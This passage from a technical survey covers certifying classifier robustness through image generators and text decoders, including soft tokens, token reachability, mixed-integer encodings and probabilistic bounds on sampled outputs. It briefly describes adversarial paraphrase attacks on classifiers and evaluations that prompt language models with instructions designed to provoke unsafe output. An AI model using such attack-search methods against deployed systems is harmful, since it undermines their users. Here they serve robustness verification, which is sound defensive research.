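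Wu and colleagues' method starts with the same two lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method checks whether the point lies on the real sigmoid curves. If it does not, the method adds a bound of two line segments that excludes the point, and the verifier runs again. For fog on colour photographs and one pair of networks, this raised the average radius they could prove from 0.219 to 0.287. The table shows how many of 100 images correctly labelled by an ordinarily trained classifier were certified.

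| Alteration | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, handwritten digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Scale, handwritten digits | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Rotation, handwritten digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Blur, colour photographs | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog, colour photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |

A latent radius is meaningful only for a particular generator, because each generator scales its latent space differently, so the 0.5 in this table can't be compared with Wong and Kolter's 3.9. The guarantee also depends on how well the generator imitates real fog or rotation. When a proof fails, the verifier may return a genuine counterexample, and a person can look at the decoded image to see whether the error is in the classifier or the generator.

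Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, bypassed the generator. They expected bounds on its output to contain far more images than necessary, so they gave the classifier and the generator a shared encoder and latent space. Their system, AuditAI, varies selected latent dimensions, such as those controlling a face's pose, and propagates bounds only through the layers from the latent vector to the label. It computes these bounds with CROWN-IBP, a tighter variant of interval bound propagation.

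One classifier detected whether a person was wearing glasses. When the pose varied, the share of faces with no proof that the classifier would label them correctly was 1% at a latent radius of 0.5, 20% at 1.0 and 48% at 2.0. For a classifier that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays, the share of images without such a proof was 12% at a radius of 1.0. Up to that radius, people asked to pick out the generated X-rays were right about half the time.

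The shortcut leaves the link between latent vectors and images unproved. Bharadhwaj and colleagues changed the brightness of tower images directly in the pixels and reported that 96 of 1,000 images certified at a radius of 0.5 were vulnerable to attack. That number may be too high, because they counted an image as vulnerable when CROWN-IBP failed to prove it safe, which does not establish that an attack exists. Even so, a latent certificate does not automatically cover changes made outside the latent space.

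A generator is also an extra network to bound, and it usually wasn't trained to be easy to verify. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) point out in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that this remains a problem even if the classifier was. Their method replaces the usual linear constraints with quadratic ones. On the decoder of a variational autoencoder, its upper bound on how badly the output could violate a stability requirement closely matched the worst violation that an attack found. Bounds on an ordinary decoder can therefore be tight, at least at that size. More recently, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies verification to decoders that reconstruct images from noisy latent symbols.

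This works for images because a generator's output is the image itself, a grid of real numbers. The verifier therefore analyses the same joined network that produces and labels the image. Saving the image to a file usually rounds each brightness value to one of 256 levels, but this moves a value by at most 1/510 of its range, and a slightly larger box covers the difference. A text decoder's last continuous outputs are its logits, and choosing a token from them can move the classifier's input a long way.

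### Soft tokens and Gumbel-softmax samples

Let u_k be the logit of token k, φ(k) its embedding and τ the temperature. The soft token is

s = Σₖ pₖ φ(k), with pₖ = exp(u_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

It involves no randomness, so it is the natural substitute for greedy decoding. To imitate sampling, one replaces each logit u_k in the formula with u_k + g_k, where

g_k = −log(−log U_k)

is Gumbel noise and U_k is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This gives the Concrete distribution of Maddison and colleagues, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, discovered independently and named the Gumbel-softmax. Ordinary sampling would emit the token with the largest u_k + g_k.

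Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "good", "fine" and "dull", with unnormalised probabilities 2, 1 and 0.5. Their logits are the logarithms of these numbers, 0.69, 0 and −0.69, and their embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). At temperature 1, the softmax divides each unnormalised probability by their total, 3.5. At temperature 0.1, it first raises each one to the tenth power, so 2 becomes 1,024 and 0.5 becomes about 0.001. The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to each logit. If the noise is 0.2 for "good", 1.5 for "fine" and −0.3 for "dull", the sums are 0.89, 1.5 and −0.99, and a sampler would emit "fine", which has the largest sum.

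| | Weight of "good" | "fine" | "dull" | Resulting vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft token, τ = 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | (0.429, 0.143) |
| Soft token, τ = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | (0.999, 0.001) |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.335 | 0.614 | 0.051 | (0.284, 0.564) |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.000 | (0.002, 0.998) |

Greedy decoding would emit "good". The soft token lies 0.59 from the embedding of "good" at temperature 1 and about 0.001 from it at temperature 0.1.

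A very low temperature has drawbacks in both training and certification. In training, Jang and colleagues found that gradients vary more from sample to sample as the temperature falls, so they started with a high temperature and lowered it to a small value above zero, with a minimum of 0.5 for their variational autoencoders. In certification, dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 widens their bounds, so an uncertainty of ±0.1 becomes ±1 at temperature 0.1.

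Jang and colleagues also describe a straight-through version for cases in which the next component needs a discrete choice. The forward pass outputs only the token with the largest weight, while the backward pass computes gradients through the smooth weights. In the example at temperature 1, the classifier would receive exactly (0, 1), the embedding of "fine", but training would adjust the decoder as if the weights had been 0.335, 0.614 and 0.051.

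The classifier therefore receives only real tokens. But this doesn't help a verifier, because a verifier bounds the forward pass, where the output still jumps from (0, 1) to (1, 0) as soon as the total for "good" exceeds the total for "fine".

### What soft text was invented for

In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) connected a text decoder to a classifier, the way a certificate would require, to generate sentences with a chosen sentiment or tense. Their decoder, an LSTM, received a latent vector in which some coordinates specified the desired attribute. At each position, it output a vector of token probabilities, which was also the input to the next step. A classifier took the resulting soft sentence as input, and the gradient of its error passed back into the decoder.

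Hu and colleagues needed the soft sentence only for this gradient. They lowered the temperature towards zero during training. The decoder learned to form sentences through a separate objective that used real text. They did not try to bound the classifier's output over a latent region.

*Content preserving text generation with attribute controls* (2018) criticises soft tokens even for training, because the decoder trains on mixtures but later runs on sampled words, and because the approximation gets worse with a large vocabulary. Its method samples real words during training as well. Other papers have kept the smooth version, such as *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025), which uses the Gumbel-softmax so that gradients can pass through discrete tokens.

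The original Gumbel-softmax experiments also used continuous samples for training and discrete ones for evaluation. Jang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on images of handwritten digits, with 20 discrete latent variables that each had ten possible values. The continuous version reached a loss of 101.5, compared with 107.8 for the straight-through version and 107.0 for the best of the older methods. Training with continuous samples found good weights for the discrete model, and this result didn't depend on the two models giving the same outputs.

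The substitution can also invalidate a bound. Training a variational autoencoder means raising a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. Maddison and colleagues warn that inserting relaxed samples into the formula without changing anything else may not give a lower bound, so they changed other terms to match the samples. Jang and colleagues accepted that their training objective was no longer a true bound, and found that optimising it still improved the true bound in practice. An approximation that usually works is good enough for training but not for a certificate, because a single exception makes a certificate false.

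### From a latent region to a certified label

Hu and colleagues' arrangement could still be given to a verifier if the number of positions T is fixed beforehand and the classifier has an embedding for every token in the decoder's vocabulary. T has to be fixed because greedy decoding stops when it emits an end-of-text token, but a softened decoder gives that token some weight at every position and never definitely stops. The same weights then produce two averages at each position, one of the decoder's embeddings, which goes into the decoder's next step, and one of the classifier's embeddings.

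The calculation begins with bound propagation, which takes the latent region Z through the decoder and gives a lower and an upper limit for each token's logit at the first position. In the three-token example, suppose each logit can move by 0.1 in either direction.

The verifier can then bound the softmax weights by dividing the logit limits by the temperature and applying the rule that Jia and colleagues used for attention. At temperature 1, the weight of "good" lies between 0.522 and 0.620, "fine" between 0.247 and 0.328, and "dull" between 0.120 and 0.169.

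These limits confine the averaged embedding to a box. The embedding's first coordinate is the weight of "good" minus the weight of "dull", so it lies between 0.522 − 0.169 = 0.353 and 0.620 − 0.120, which is about 0.499 when computed from the unrounded weights. The second coordinate is the weight of "fine" minus the weight of "dull", and lies between 0.078 and 0.208.

Treating the weights as independent ignores that they add up to 1, so the computed range can be too wide. If all three embeddings had a third coordinate equal to 5, every average would also have a 5 there, but treating the weights as independent gives a range from 4.44 to 5.58. To compute the exact maximum under both constraints, we start every weight at its lower limit, then give the remaining weight to the tokens with the largest coordinates first, up to their upper limits, until the total reaches 1. Reversing the order gives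 the minimum.

In an autoregressive decoder, the box around the first soft token becomes part of the input for the second position. The verifier uses it to compute new logit bounds, then new weights and a new box, and repeats this through position T. Uncertainty from earlier positions enters the bounds for later ones, which doesn't happen in decoders that produce all positions at once.

Finally, the T boxes go into the classifier. Take the case of a one-word text and a classifier that computes x₁ + x₂ and assigns a positive label to any score above zero. The lower limit on the score is 0.353 + 0.078, or about 0.43, which certifies the positive label. The lowest score the weights actually allow is higher, about 0.49, because the box treats the two coordinates as independent and the weights do not.

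In general, the whole calculation bounds

F(z) = g(s₁(z), …, s_T(z)),

where s_t(z) is the soft token at position t and g is the classifier after its embedding lookup. A positive lower limit on F proves the label for every soft sequence that comes from Z. It says nothing yet about hard tokens, which need a separate argument.

A Gumbel-softmax version also adds noise to the logits. This noise has no upper limit, so no finite box contains every possible draw. One could fix the noise, so that it only adds a constant to each logit, and certify that particular draw. Alternatively, one could cut the noise off at some level and accept a small probability that the certificate does not apply.

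#### Why the approach is plausible

Each part of this calculation builds on existing methods. Jia and colleagues worked out interval rules for LSTMs and attention, and Wu and colleagues state that their refinement method extends to the softmax. Softmax bounds tighter than simple intervals also exist. Both *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) and *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) cite work by Wei and colleagues on convex bounds for the softmax. Branch-and-bound divides a region into smaller pieces whenever the bounds are too loose, and proves each piece separately. This works best in few dimensions. Mirman and colleagues' latent vectors had 32 or 64 dimensions, whereas a review of 200 words with 300 coordinates per word has 60,000.

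The softened pipeline would also cover changes that a substitution list can't, because nearby latent vectors may decode to sentences with a different word order or a different number of words, up to the limit T. Every step is differentiable, so one could include the final bound in the training objective, as Gowal and colleagues did for images, and train the decoder and classifier together until the bound is tight. When a proof fails, one can decode the latent vector that caused the failure and read the sentence.

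The obvious obstacle is the size of the decoder's output. The generators that Wu and colleagues used for colour photographs had 3,072 sigmoid outputs, all computed in one step. A decoder with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens computes a million softmax weights, and the bounds at each position after the first depend on the bounds at earlier positions.

Literature searches up to December 2026 found no published certificate of a text classifier computed through a softened text decoder. In 2021 Bharadhwaj and colleagues hoped their work would lead to similar auditing tools for language models, but their experiments were all on images. Recent certificates for text classifiers mostly don't involve a decoder. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies a label against changes to a limited number of tokens, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes certificates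 based on randomly replacing or masking words. Both smooth over the tokens themselves, so neither needs soft tokens.

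## Decoders with continuous latents or parallel output

Soft tokens cause the most trouble when they are fed back into the decoder, because every later position then depends on a vector that the real decoder would never receive. A decoder that doesn't feed its tokens back avoids this. It is one continuous network from the latent vector z to the logits, and it chooses all its tokens in a single rounding step after the last layer.

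This is the best argument for changing the decoder instead of softening it. The verifier can bound the logits of the decoder that actually runs, and uncertainty no longer carries over from one position to the next. The verifier also needs no softmax bounds or temperature, since the order of the logits determines the token. One discontinuity remains, but the verifier can list its finite set of outcomes at each position.

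### Continuous input and parallel output

A continuous latent input gives the verifier a region Z. With parallel output, the decoder computes the logits for all positions without using any token it has already emitted. A decoder can have either property without the other.

Sentence autoencoders usually have a continuous input but emit their tokens one at a time. The best known is *SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023), which compresses a sentence in any of 200 languages into a single vector and turns that vector back into text. Its decoder has 24 Transformer layers and attends to the vector at each decoding step. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) run this decoder with beam search, which keeps the five best partial sentences and extends them token by token. In *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, Moraffah and Liu (2024) attack classifiers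 using OPTIMUS, an autoencoder that joins a BERT encoder to a GPT-2 decoder and also generates word by word. SONAR's successor, described in *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), still has a decoder that turns fixed-size vectors into text.

Some embedding models have no decoder, and recovering text from their vectors can involve even more feedback. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) describes a method that generates a first guess, embeds it, compares the result with the target vector and generates a corrected text. The method repeats this several times, using whole sentences of emitted tokens as input to the next round.

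Parallel translation decoders produce every word of the translation at once, often after predicting its length, but their input is a sentence of discrete tokens. For verification, one could define a region around the encoder's continuous outputs, but would then need a reason to think that the region represents a meaningful set of sentences.

Diffusion language models start from noise or blanks and refine a whole stretch of text in several passes. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds. Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA start with a sequence of masks and replace them with tokens in no fixed left-to-right order. The tokens from one pass are part of the input to the next, so discrete choices still affect later passes. Plaid denoises continuous vectors that correspond to tokens, so it can leave rounding until the end.

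Guo and colleagues' own model, Cola DLM, represents each token by a latent of 16 numbers. A diffusion network generates these latents in blocks of 16, and each block depends on the latents of earlier blocks instead of their tokens. A separate decoder turns the latents into text, and each of its positions attends only to itself and earlier positions. Guo and colleagues write the decoder as p(x | z₀), the probability of the text given the latents. This formula fits both a decoder that converts all the latents at once and one that feeds tokens back into itself, so a verifier would have to check the implementation to see which it is.

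| Decoder | Continuous latent input | Feeds emitted tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| SONAR, OPTIMUS | Yes | Yes, after every token |
| Parallel translation decoder | No, unless the region starts at the encoder's output | No |
| LLaDA | No | Yes, after every pass |
| Plaid | Yes, vectors aligned with tokens | Not before the final rounding |
| Cola DLM | Yes, one latent per token | Not between blocks; depends on the implementation within the decoder |

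### Rounding and its cells

Suppose the last layer turns a vector h into the logit w_v · h + b_v for each token v. Greedy decoding can emit v wherever

(w_v − w_k) · h + b_v − b_k ≥ 0 for every other token k.

Each inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary, so the vectors that round to v form a convex region with flat sides, called the token's cell.

Other decoders round h to the token with the nearest embedding. The squared distance from h to φ(v) is ‖h‖² − 2φ(v) · h + ‖φ(v)‖², and ‖h‖² is the same for every token. The nearest token is therefore the one with the largest value of

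φ(v) · h − ‖φ(v)‖²/2.

This is a logit with w_v = φ(v) and b_v = −‖φ(v)‖²/2, so a verifier can treat both rules in the same way.

In the earlier three-token vocabulary, "good" is at (1, 0), "fine" at (0, 1) and "dull" at (−1, −1). Under nearest-embedding rounding, the cell of "good" contains the points with x₁ ≥ x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ −0.5. The point (0.4, 0.1) is about 0.21 from the cell's nearest side, so every vector within that distance of the point rounds to "good" and the classifier receives exactly (1, 0).

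If the final vectors stay inside one cell at every position, the decoder emits the same text for all of Z, and running the classifier once gives a certificate. But that certificate covers only one sentence. A region meant to contain paraphrases has to cross some cell boundaries, so the verifier must determine which cells the region can enter.

### A sound recipe for a parallel decoder

Write u_t(v) for the logit of token v at position t. Bound propagation gives limits that hold for every z in Z:

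L_t(v) ≤ u_t(v) ≤ U_t(v).

At each position, the verifier finds the largest of the lower limits and keeps the tokens whose upper limit reaches it:

R_t = { v : U_t(v) ≥ max_k L_t(k) }.

These are the reachable tokens. The test never removes a token that the decoder can emit. If the decoder emits v at position t for some z in Z, then v has the highest logit there, so

U_t(v) ≥ u_t(v) ≥ u_t(k) ≥ L_t(k) for every k,

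and v passes the test. Using ≥ instead of > keeps tokens that tie for first place.

The verifier then takes the convex hull of the classifier's embeddings of the reachable tokens at each position, and bounds the classifier's output over all the hulls together. Every emitted text corresponds to one corner from each hull, so the inclusion argument for word substitutions applies unchanged.

Bounding each logit separately can leave candidates that the decoder never emits, because two logits may rise and fall together. It is better to bound their difference. The decoder cannot emit v if u_t(v) − u_t(k) stays below zero throughout Z for some k. With a linear last layer, this difference is (w_v − w_k) · h + b_v − b_k, which is no harder to bound than a single logit. Comparing every token with the one that has the highest logit at the centre of Z removes many candidates, and further comparisons can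 remove more.

The recipe assumes a fixed number of positions. If the decoder can emit either the end-of-text token or another token at some position, the verifier has to certify both the texts that end there and those that continue. If the decoder predicts the length first, the verifier needs a certificate for each length that Z can produce. The classifier also has to receive the decoder's tokens unchanged. If a program converts them to text and tokenizes it again, "un" and "happy" might merge into a single token that is on neither position's list.

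### Sentences that the decoder never emits

The example decoder has three positions and one latent coordinate z between −1 and 1. Its logits are listed below, and every unlisted token has a logit of −2. Ties go to the token listed first.

| Position | Token | Logit | Limits over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "was" | 2 + z | [1, 3] |
| 2 | "never" | −z | [−1, 1] |
| 2 | "always" | z | [−1, 1] |
| 3 | "dull" | −z | [−1, 1] |
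| 3 | "good" | z | [−1, 1] |
| 3 | "fine" | 3z − 1 | [−4, 2] |

The largest lower limit is 1 at the first position and −1 at the other two, which rules out the unlisted tokens. The reachable tokens are "was" at the first position, "never" and "always" at the second, and "dull", "good" and "fine" at the third, which makes 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 sentences. But the decoder emits only three of them: "was never dull" when z is at most 0, "was always good" when z is above 0 and at most 0.5, and "was always fine" when z is above 0.5.

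Suppose the classifier multiplies a number for the second word by a number for the third. It uses −1 for "never", 1 for "always", −1 for "dull", 1 for "good" and 0.5 for "fine", and labels the sentence positive if the product is above zero. The three emitted sentences score 1, 1 and 0.5. The other three score −1, −1 and −0.5, which is correct because they are criticisms. The hulls at both positions run from −1 to 1, so the lowest product is −1 and the method returns "unknown". It cannot certify the positive label for a set that includes three negative sentences.

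Dividing Z into pieces solves most of this. For z between −1 and −0.1, only "was never dull" remains. For z between 0.1 and 1, "was always good" and "was always fine" remain, and the lowest score is 0.5. This certifies 90% of the region. The piece from −0.1 to 0.1 still leaves four sentences, two of which the decoder never emits, and smaller pieces around zero have the same problem. The verifier can remove these two sentences by checking the positions jointly. No latent value gives both "always" and "dull", because "always" requires z > 0 and "dull" requires z ≤ 0. In a real decoder, each such check is another verification problem, and three reachable tokens at each of 20 positions can give about 3.5 billion combinations.

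The difference test also helps on smaller pieces. For z between 0.1 and 0.4, the logit of "fine" can be as high as 0.2 and that of "good" as low as 0.1, so separate limits can't rule out either word. But the logit of "fine" minus that of "good" is 2z − 1, which is at most −0.2 on this piece, so the difference test rules out "fine".

The example depends on both positions switching at exactly z = 0. If the third position switched at 0.1 instead, the decoder would actually emit "was always dull" for latents between 0 and 0.1. Parallel translation decoders are prone to this kind of error, mixing parts of two good translations into a bad one, because they pick each word without access to the words picked at other positions. An autoregressive decoder can avoid it by taking "always" into account when it picks the next word. Removing this feedback makes certification easier but can make the text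 worse.

### Reconstruction under noise

Using continuous latents no longer has to make text much worse. Guo and colleagues trained Cola DLM, LLaDA and an ordinary autoregressive model on the same data, at about two billion parameters each. Cola DLM had the best average over eight benchmarks at the largest amount of compute, although the autoregressive model was competitive at smaller amounts.

They also added noise to the latents before decoding them. The reconstruction score was nearly perfect without noise, about 0.92 at noise level 250 out of 1,000, and lower under heavier noise. This is good evidence that the decoder tolerates small errors from its own diffusion network. But if 0.92 is the share of correct tokens and the errors are independent, only about 19% of 20-token sentences come back unchanged.

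Landau and colleagues compared three sentence embeddings as targets for decoding brain recordings. When sentences were encoded and decoded again, the reconstruction score was 0.981 for SONAR, 0.888 for OpenAI's ADA and 0.813 for T5. They then added noise to the vectors and measured how closely reconstruction quality followed the amount of noise, which they call soft reversibility. ADA scored 0.925 and SONAR 0.902, but T5 scored only 0.333. T5's reconstruction score without noise was not much lower than ADA's, so good reconstruction from the original vectors doesn't imply that quality will closely follow the amount of noise. Soft reversibility also doesn't measure the share of sentences preserved or limit the damage from any particular change to a vector.

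Averages like these cannot replace a worst-case bound, because random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction. A 20-token text in Cola DLM has 20 × 16 = 320 latent coordinates. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate gives a vector about σ√320, or 17.9σ, long, but its component in any one direction is typically only about σ. If the text changes across a flat boundary 4σ away, random noise crosses that boundary about once in 30,000 draws, so a test with a few thousand samples would probably find no change. But a ball large enough to contain typical noise has a radius of 17.9σ, so it includes points just beyond the boundary, and a certificate for the ball has to account for the changed text there.

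An average can also hide a failure on a whole class of inputs. Guo and colleagues tested a version of Cola DLM that compresses two tokens into each latent. Its average score on three tasks was 9.13, compared with 15.87 for the version with one token per latent. The difference came from prompts with an odd number of tokens, on which the compressed version scored 0.26. On prompts with an even number, it scored 18.12, slightly better than the other version.

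### Repeated denoising

A diffusion model without token feedback still applies its network many times, each time to the previous result. Guo and colleagues use 16 denoising steps for a block of 16 tokens. An autoregressive decoder would also need 16 sequential steps, so at this setting the verifier has to follow as many network applications for either model. Cola DLM keeps most of its performance with eight to ten steps, which would reduce that number by up to half.

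The size of the problem depends on how sensitive the network is. In analysing errors in the prompt's latents, Guo and colleagues give a bound of the form

‖ẑ_t − z*_t‖ ≤ e^(Lt) ∫₀ᵗ ‖δ‖ ds,

where δ is the error in the direction of movement and L limits how fast that direction can change as the latent changes. The same reasoning applies to two starting points in a region. After a full run, with t = 1, the distance between them can have grown by a factor of at most e^L, which is about 20 for L = 3 and about 22,000 for L = 10. Real trajectories may spread much less, or even come together, but a verifier has to prove that they do.

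Interval bounds can grow even when every decoder step shrinks the region of possible latents. Suppose each step replaces z with z − z/16. After 16 steps, the region's true radius is (15/16)¹⁶, or about 36%, of the original. Interval arithmetic treats z and z/16 as independent and adds their radii, so its bound grows by a factor of 17/16 at each step and ends at about 264% of the original. A better method can avoid this by simplifying the step to 15z/16 before computing bounds, but such simplification is harder when a large nonlinear network computes the step.

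Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence, makes the intervals wider still. Guo and colleagues run Cola DLM with guidance at strength 7. At that strength, the usual formula takes seven times the network's output with the prompt and subtracts six times its output without the prompt. If both outputs have intervals of radius r, the result has an interval of radius 13r.

Placing Z around the latents of an existing sentence, instead of around the initial noise, leaves out the diffusion network. The verifier then only has to bound the text decoder, which has four Transformer blocks in Cola DLM. But each latent belongs to one token, so small movements would probably swap individual words more often than reorganise the sentence, and a synonym list already covers many such swaps. SONAR's single vector for the whole sentence is better suited to paraphrases, but SONAR's decoder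 feeds tokens back as input.

### How sentences change in a continuous latent

Even the centre of a latent region may not decode to the original sentence. In one example from Duquenne and colleagues, SONAR turned "cautioned" into "warned" and "early days" into "early stages". Their experiments suggest that exact reconstruction conflicts with organising the space by meaning. Adding plain reconstruction to the translation objective gave a reconstruction score of 94.6, but the model then failed 65.7% of the time to pick the right translation from a set that included deliberately misleading alternatives. The final version of SONAR failed only 15.2% of the time, but its reconstruction score was 41.7. For certification, one would want both a centre that decodes accurately and neighbours with similar meanings.

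Zinkovich and colleagues searched around SONAR vectors for paraphrases that confuse models which find objects in images from a written description. They sampled vectors from a normal distribution centred on the original, decoded them, and used reinforcement learning to move the distribution towards wordings that confused the models. A penalty on the squared distance kept the centre of the distribution near the original vector. This did not guarantee that the decoded sentences were valid paraphrases, and some sounded unnatural, so they filtered the results with a language model, a similarity threshold, and rules for capital letters and final punctuation. When people checked a sample of 310 pairs from several attack methods, only 67% of the sentences that the best filter accepted were valid paraphrases. Moraffah and Liu, who used OPTIMUS, added a penalty for changes in meaning because keeping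 the latent perturbations small did not reliably preserve meaning.

Moving a latent vector can also change the length of the decoded sentence. Zinkovich and colleagues found one SONAR coordinate with a correlation of −0.956 with the number of tokens, compared with an average absolute correlation of 0.20 for randomly chosen coordinates. A ball around a SONAR vector includes movement along that coordinate, so a verifier would have to allow for changes in length as well as in wording.

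## Certifying over tokens without a continuous substitute

A verifier can handle the decoder's choice of token without a smooth substitute. It can write the choice exactly as a set of constraints, search through the texts that the choices lead to, or run the classifier on thousands of randomly altered texts and draw a statistical conclusion. These methods work with tokens that a decoder can emit, so they don't need to transfer a proof from mixtures to tokens. However, they are slower or give a less certain guarantee.

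### A binary variable for each token

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, set out to prove that an image-captioning network never writes a caption longer than a given length. The captioner is autoregressive and uses greedy decoding, so the proof has to account for each emitted token being fed back into the network. They expressed the whole network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables take any real value and others only 0 or 1. Given enough time, a solver either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

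Earlier work had already encoded ReLU layers this way, with one binary variable per neuron to record whether its input is positive. The new part was the choice of token. Suppose the logit o_y of each token y lies between l_y and u_y, and let u be the largest of the upper limits. The constraints are

m ≥ o_y for every token y
m ≤ o_y + (u − l_y)(1 − δ_y) for every token y
Σ_y δ_y = 1, where each δ_y is 0 or 1.

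The first line makes m at least as large as every logit. If δ_y = 1, the second line becomes m ≤ o_y, so y must have the highest logit. If δ_y = 0, the second line only requires m ≤ o_y + u − l_y, which is always true because o_y is at least l_y and m is at most u. The last line selects exactly one token, and the decoder's next input is

Σ_y δ_y emb(y),

where emb(y) is the embedding of y. This has the same form as a soft token, but one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the sum is the embedding of the emitted token.

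Repeating the constraints for every position gives a single program in which all positions depend on the same input variables. This helps with the decoder that emits "was never dull", "was always good" and "was always fine", for which bounding the positions separately allowed three sentences that it never emits. In the exact program, "always" requires z ≥ 0 and "dull" requires z ≤ 0, so they can occur together only at z = 0. The logits are tied there and the constraints allow either word, but running the decoder at that point shows that it emits "was never dull".

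#### Letting the binaries take values in between

Solvers usually start by letting every binary variable take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. This is a relaxation in the optimisation sense, so its bounds also hold for the exact problem. The decoder's next input becomes a weighted average of token embeddings, which lies in their convex hull. The possible averages include the embedding of the emitted token because δ_y = 1 is still allowed.

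The earlier vocabulary of "good", "fine" and "dull" shows the difference from a soft token. The logits were 0.69, 0 and −0.69, each uncertain by 0.1, so greedy decoding always emits "good". At temperature 1 the softmax weight of "good" ranged from 0.522 to 0.620, which excludes the correct weight of 1. For the relaxed program, rearranging the second constraint gives

δ_y ≤ 1 − (m − o_y)/(u − l_y).

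For "fine", m − o_y is at least 0.49 and u − l_y is 0.89, so its weight is at most 0.45. The same calculation limits "dull" to 0.25, which leaves "good" with a weight between 0.30 and 1. This region is wider than the softmax region, but it contains the token the decoder emits. The test for reachable tokens can shrink it further. The highest possible logit of "fine" is 0.1 and the lowest possible logit of "good" is 0.59, so the verifier can set the variables for "fine" and "dull" to zero in advance, which leaves "good" with a weight of exactly 1.

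If the relaxed bound is too loose, the solver uses branch-and-bound, setting a binary variable to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another. Once it has set all these variables, nothing is relaxed. The method is therefore sound and, apart from ties, complete, but the number of copies can double with each variable set.

#### Proofs for a small captioner

To show that every caption ends within K steps, Wang and colleagues subtracted the end marker's score from the highest score of any other token at each of the first K positions. They then used a solver to search for the input that maximizes the smallest of these K margins. If that maximum is negative, the end marker scores highest at one or more of the K positions for every permitted input.

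They tested the method on 28-by-112-pixel images of one to three handwritten digits. The caption lists the digits from left to right. The network had a four-layer encoder and a recurrent ReLU decoder with a hidden state of 32 numbers, and it captioned 91.2% of test images correctly. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and each could change by up to a given radius. The solver had 30 minutes per image to prove that no such changes could make the caption longer than the correct one.

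The solver found proofs at small radii. At larger radii it ran out of time more often, leaving many images undecided. Attacks had not lengthened any captions at radii up to 0.01, which is consistent with the proofs. At a radius of 0.1, an attack changed the caption of one image from "6, 1" to "6, 1, 1".

The paper's attacks also cover a translation model, but its verification experiments cover only this captioner, whose vocabulary needs little more than the ten digits. The text decoder with a million softmax weights would need a binary variable in place of each weight. Tight logit bounds could remove most of these variables, but interval arithmetic may not provide such bounds in a deep network. LSTMs and attention also contain products and smooth functions, which linear constraints can only approximate.

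These proofs concern the length of the output. To certify a label instead, one would add the classifier's layers to the same program, feed them Σ_y δ_y φ(y), where φ(y) is the classifier's own embedding of y, and minimise the correct label's lead over the others. The encoding allows this, but the added layers make an already difficult program larger.

### Searching the tree of outputs

Greedy decoding produces one response to each prompt, but sampling can produce an enormous number. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a sampled response passes a check. The check can be any deterministic program that takes the finished response as input, so it could be a text classifier that must return a particular label. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the results below come from the November 2026 revision.

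The method stores its progress in a trie, a tree that starts from the empty response and adds one token along each branch. Every node is therefore the beginning of a response. Its probability is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it:

μ(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

The leaves of the tree form the frontier. Some are finished responses that passed the check, some are finished responses that failed it, and the rest are unresolved, either because they are unfinished or because nobody has run the check on them yet. When the tree grows, the children of a node divide its probability among themselves, so the probabilities of all the leaves always add up to 1. This gives the bounds

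lower = total probability of the leaves that passed
upper = 1 − total probability of the leaves that failed.

One bound is computed as if everything unresolved fails, and the other as if it all passes. Both bounds are therefore sound after every step, so the search can stop at any time.

At each step the method takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If that leaf is a finished response, the method runs the check on it. Otherwise it runs the language model once and adds a child for every possible next token. A response can never be more probable than its beginning, so the method reaches likely responses before rare ones. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other method of growing the tree one node at a time can resolve everything above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

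Suppose a paraphrasing model receives "the acting saved a weak script", and we want to check whether a sentiment classifier labels the paraphrase positive. The search might go as follows.

| Paraphrase | Probability | Label | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None checked yet | | | 0 | 1 |
| "good acting rescues a poor script" | 0.60 | Positive | 0.60 | 1 |
| "the cast saves a thin script" | 0.25 | Positive | 0.85 | 1 |
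| "the script was weak" | 0.10 | Negative | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The remaining probability of 0.05 may be spread over thousands of unexplored texts, but whatever their labels are, the paraphrase keeps the positive label with a probability between 0.85 and 0.90. This satisfies a requirement of 80%, but whether the probability reaches 90% is undecided, since every unexplored text would have to keep the positive label. It is impossible to prove that the label never changes, because one paraphrase already changes it.

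#### Results on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts per task, preceding each request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt safe if the response had at least a 0.9 probability of passing the check, and risky otherwise. One check detected insecure code, and another was Detoxify, a text classifier that scores toxicity. Both tasks had a limit of 32 tokens per response and 2,500 model runs per prompt.

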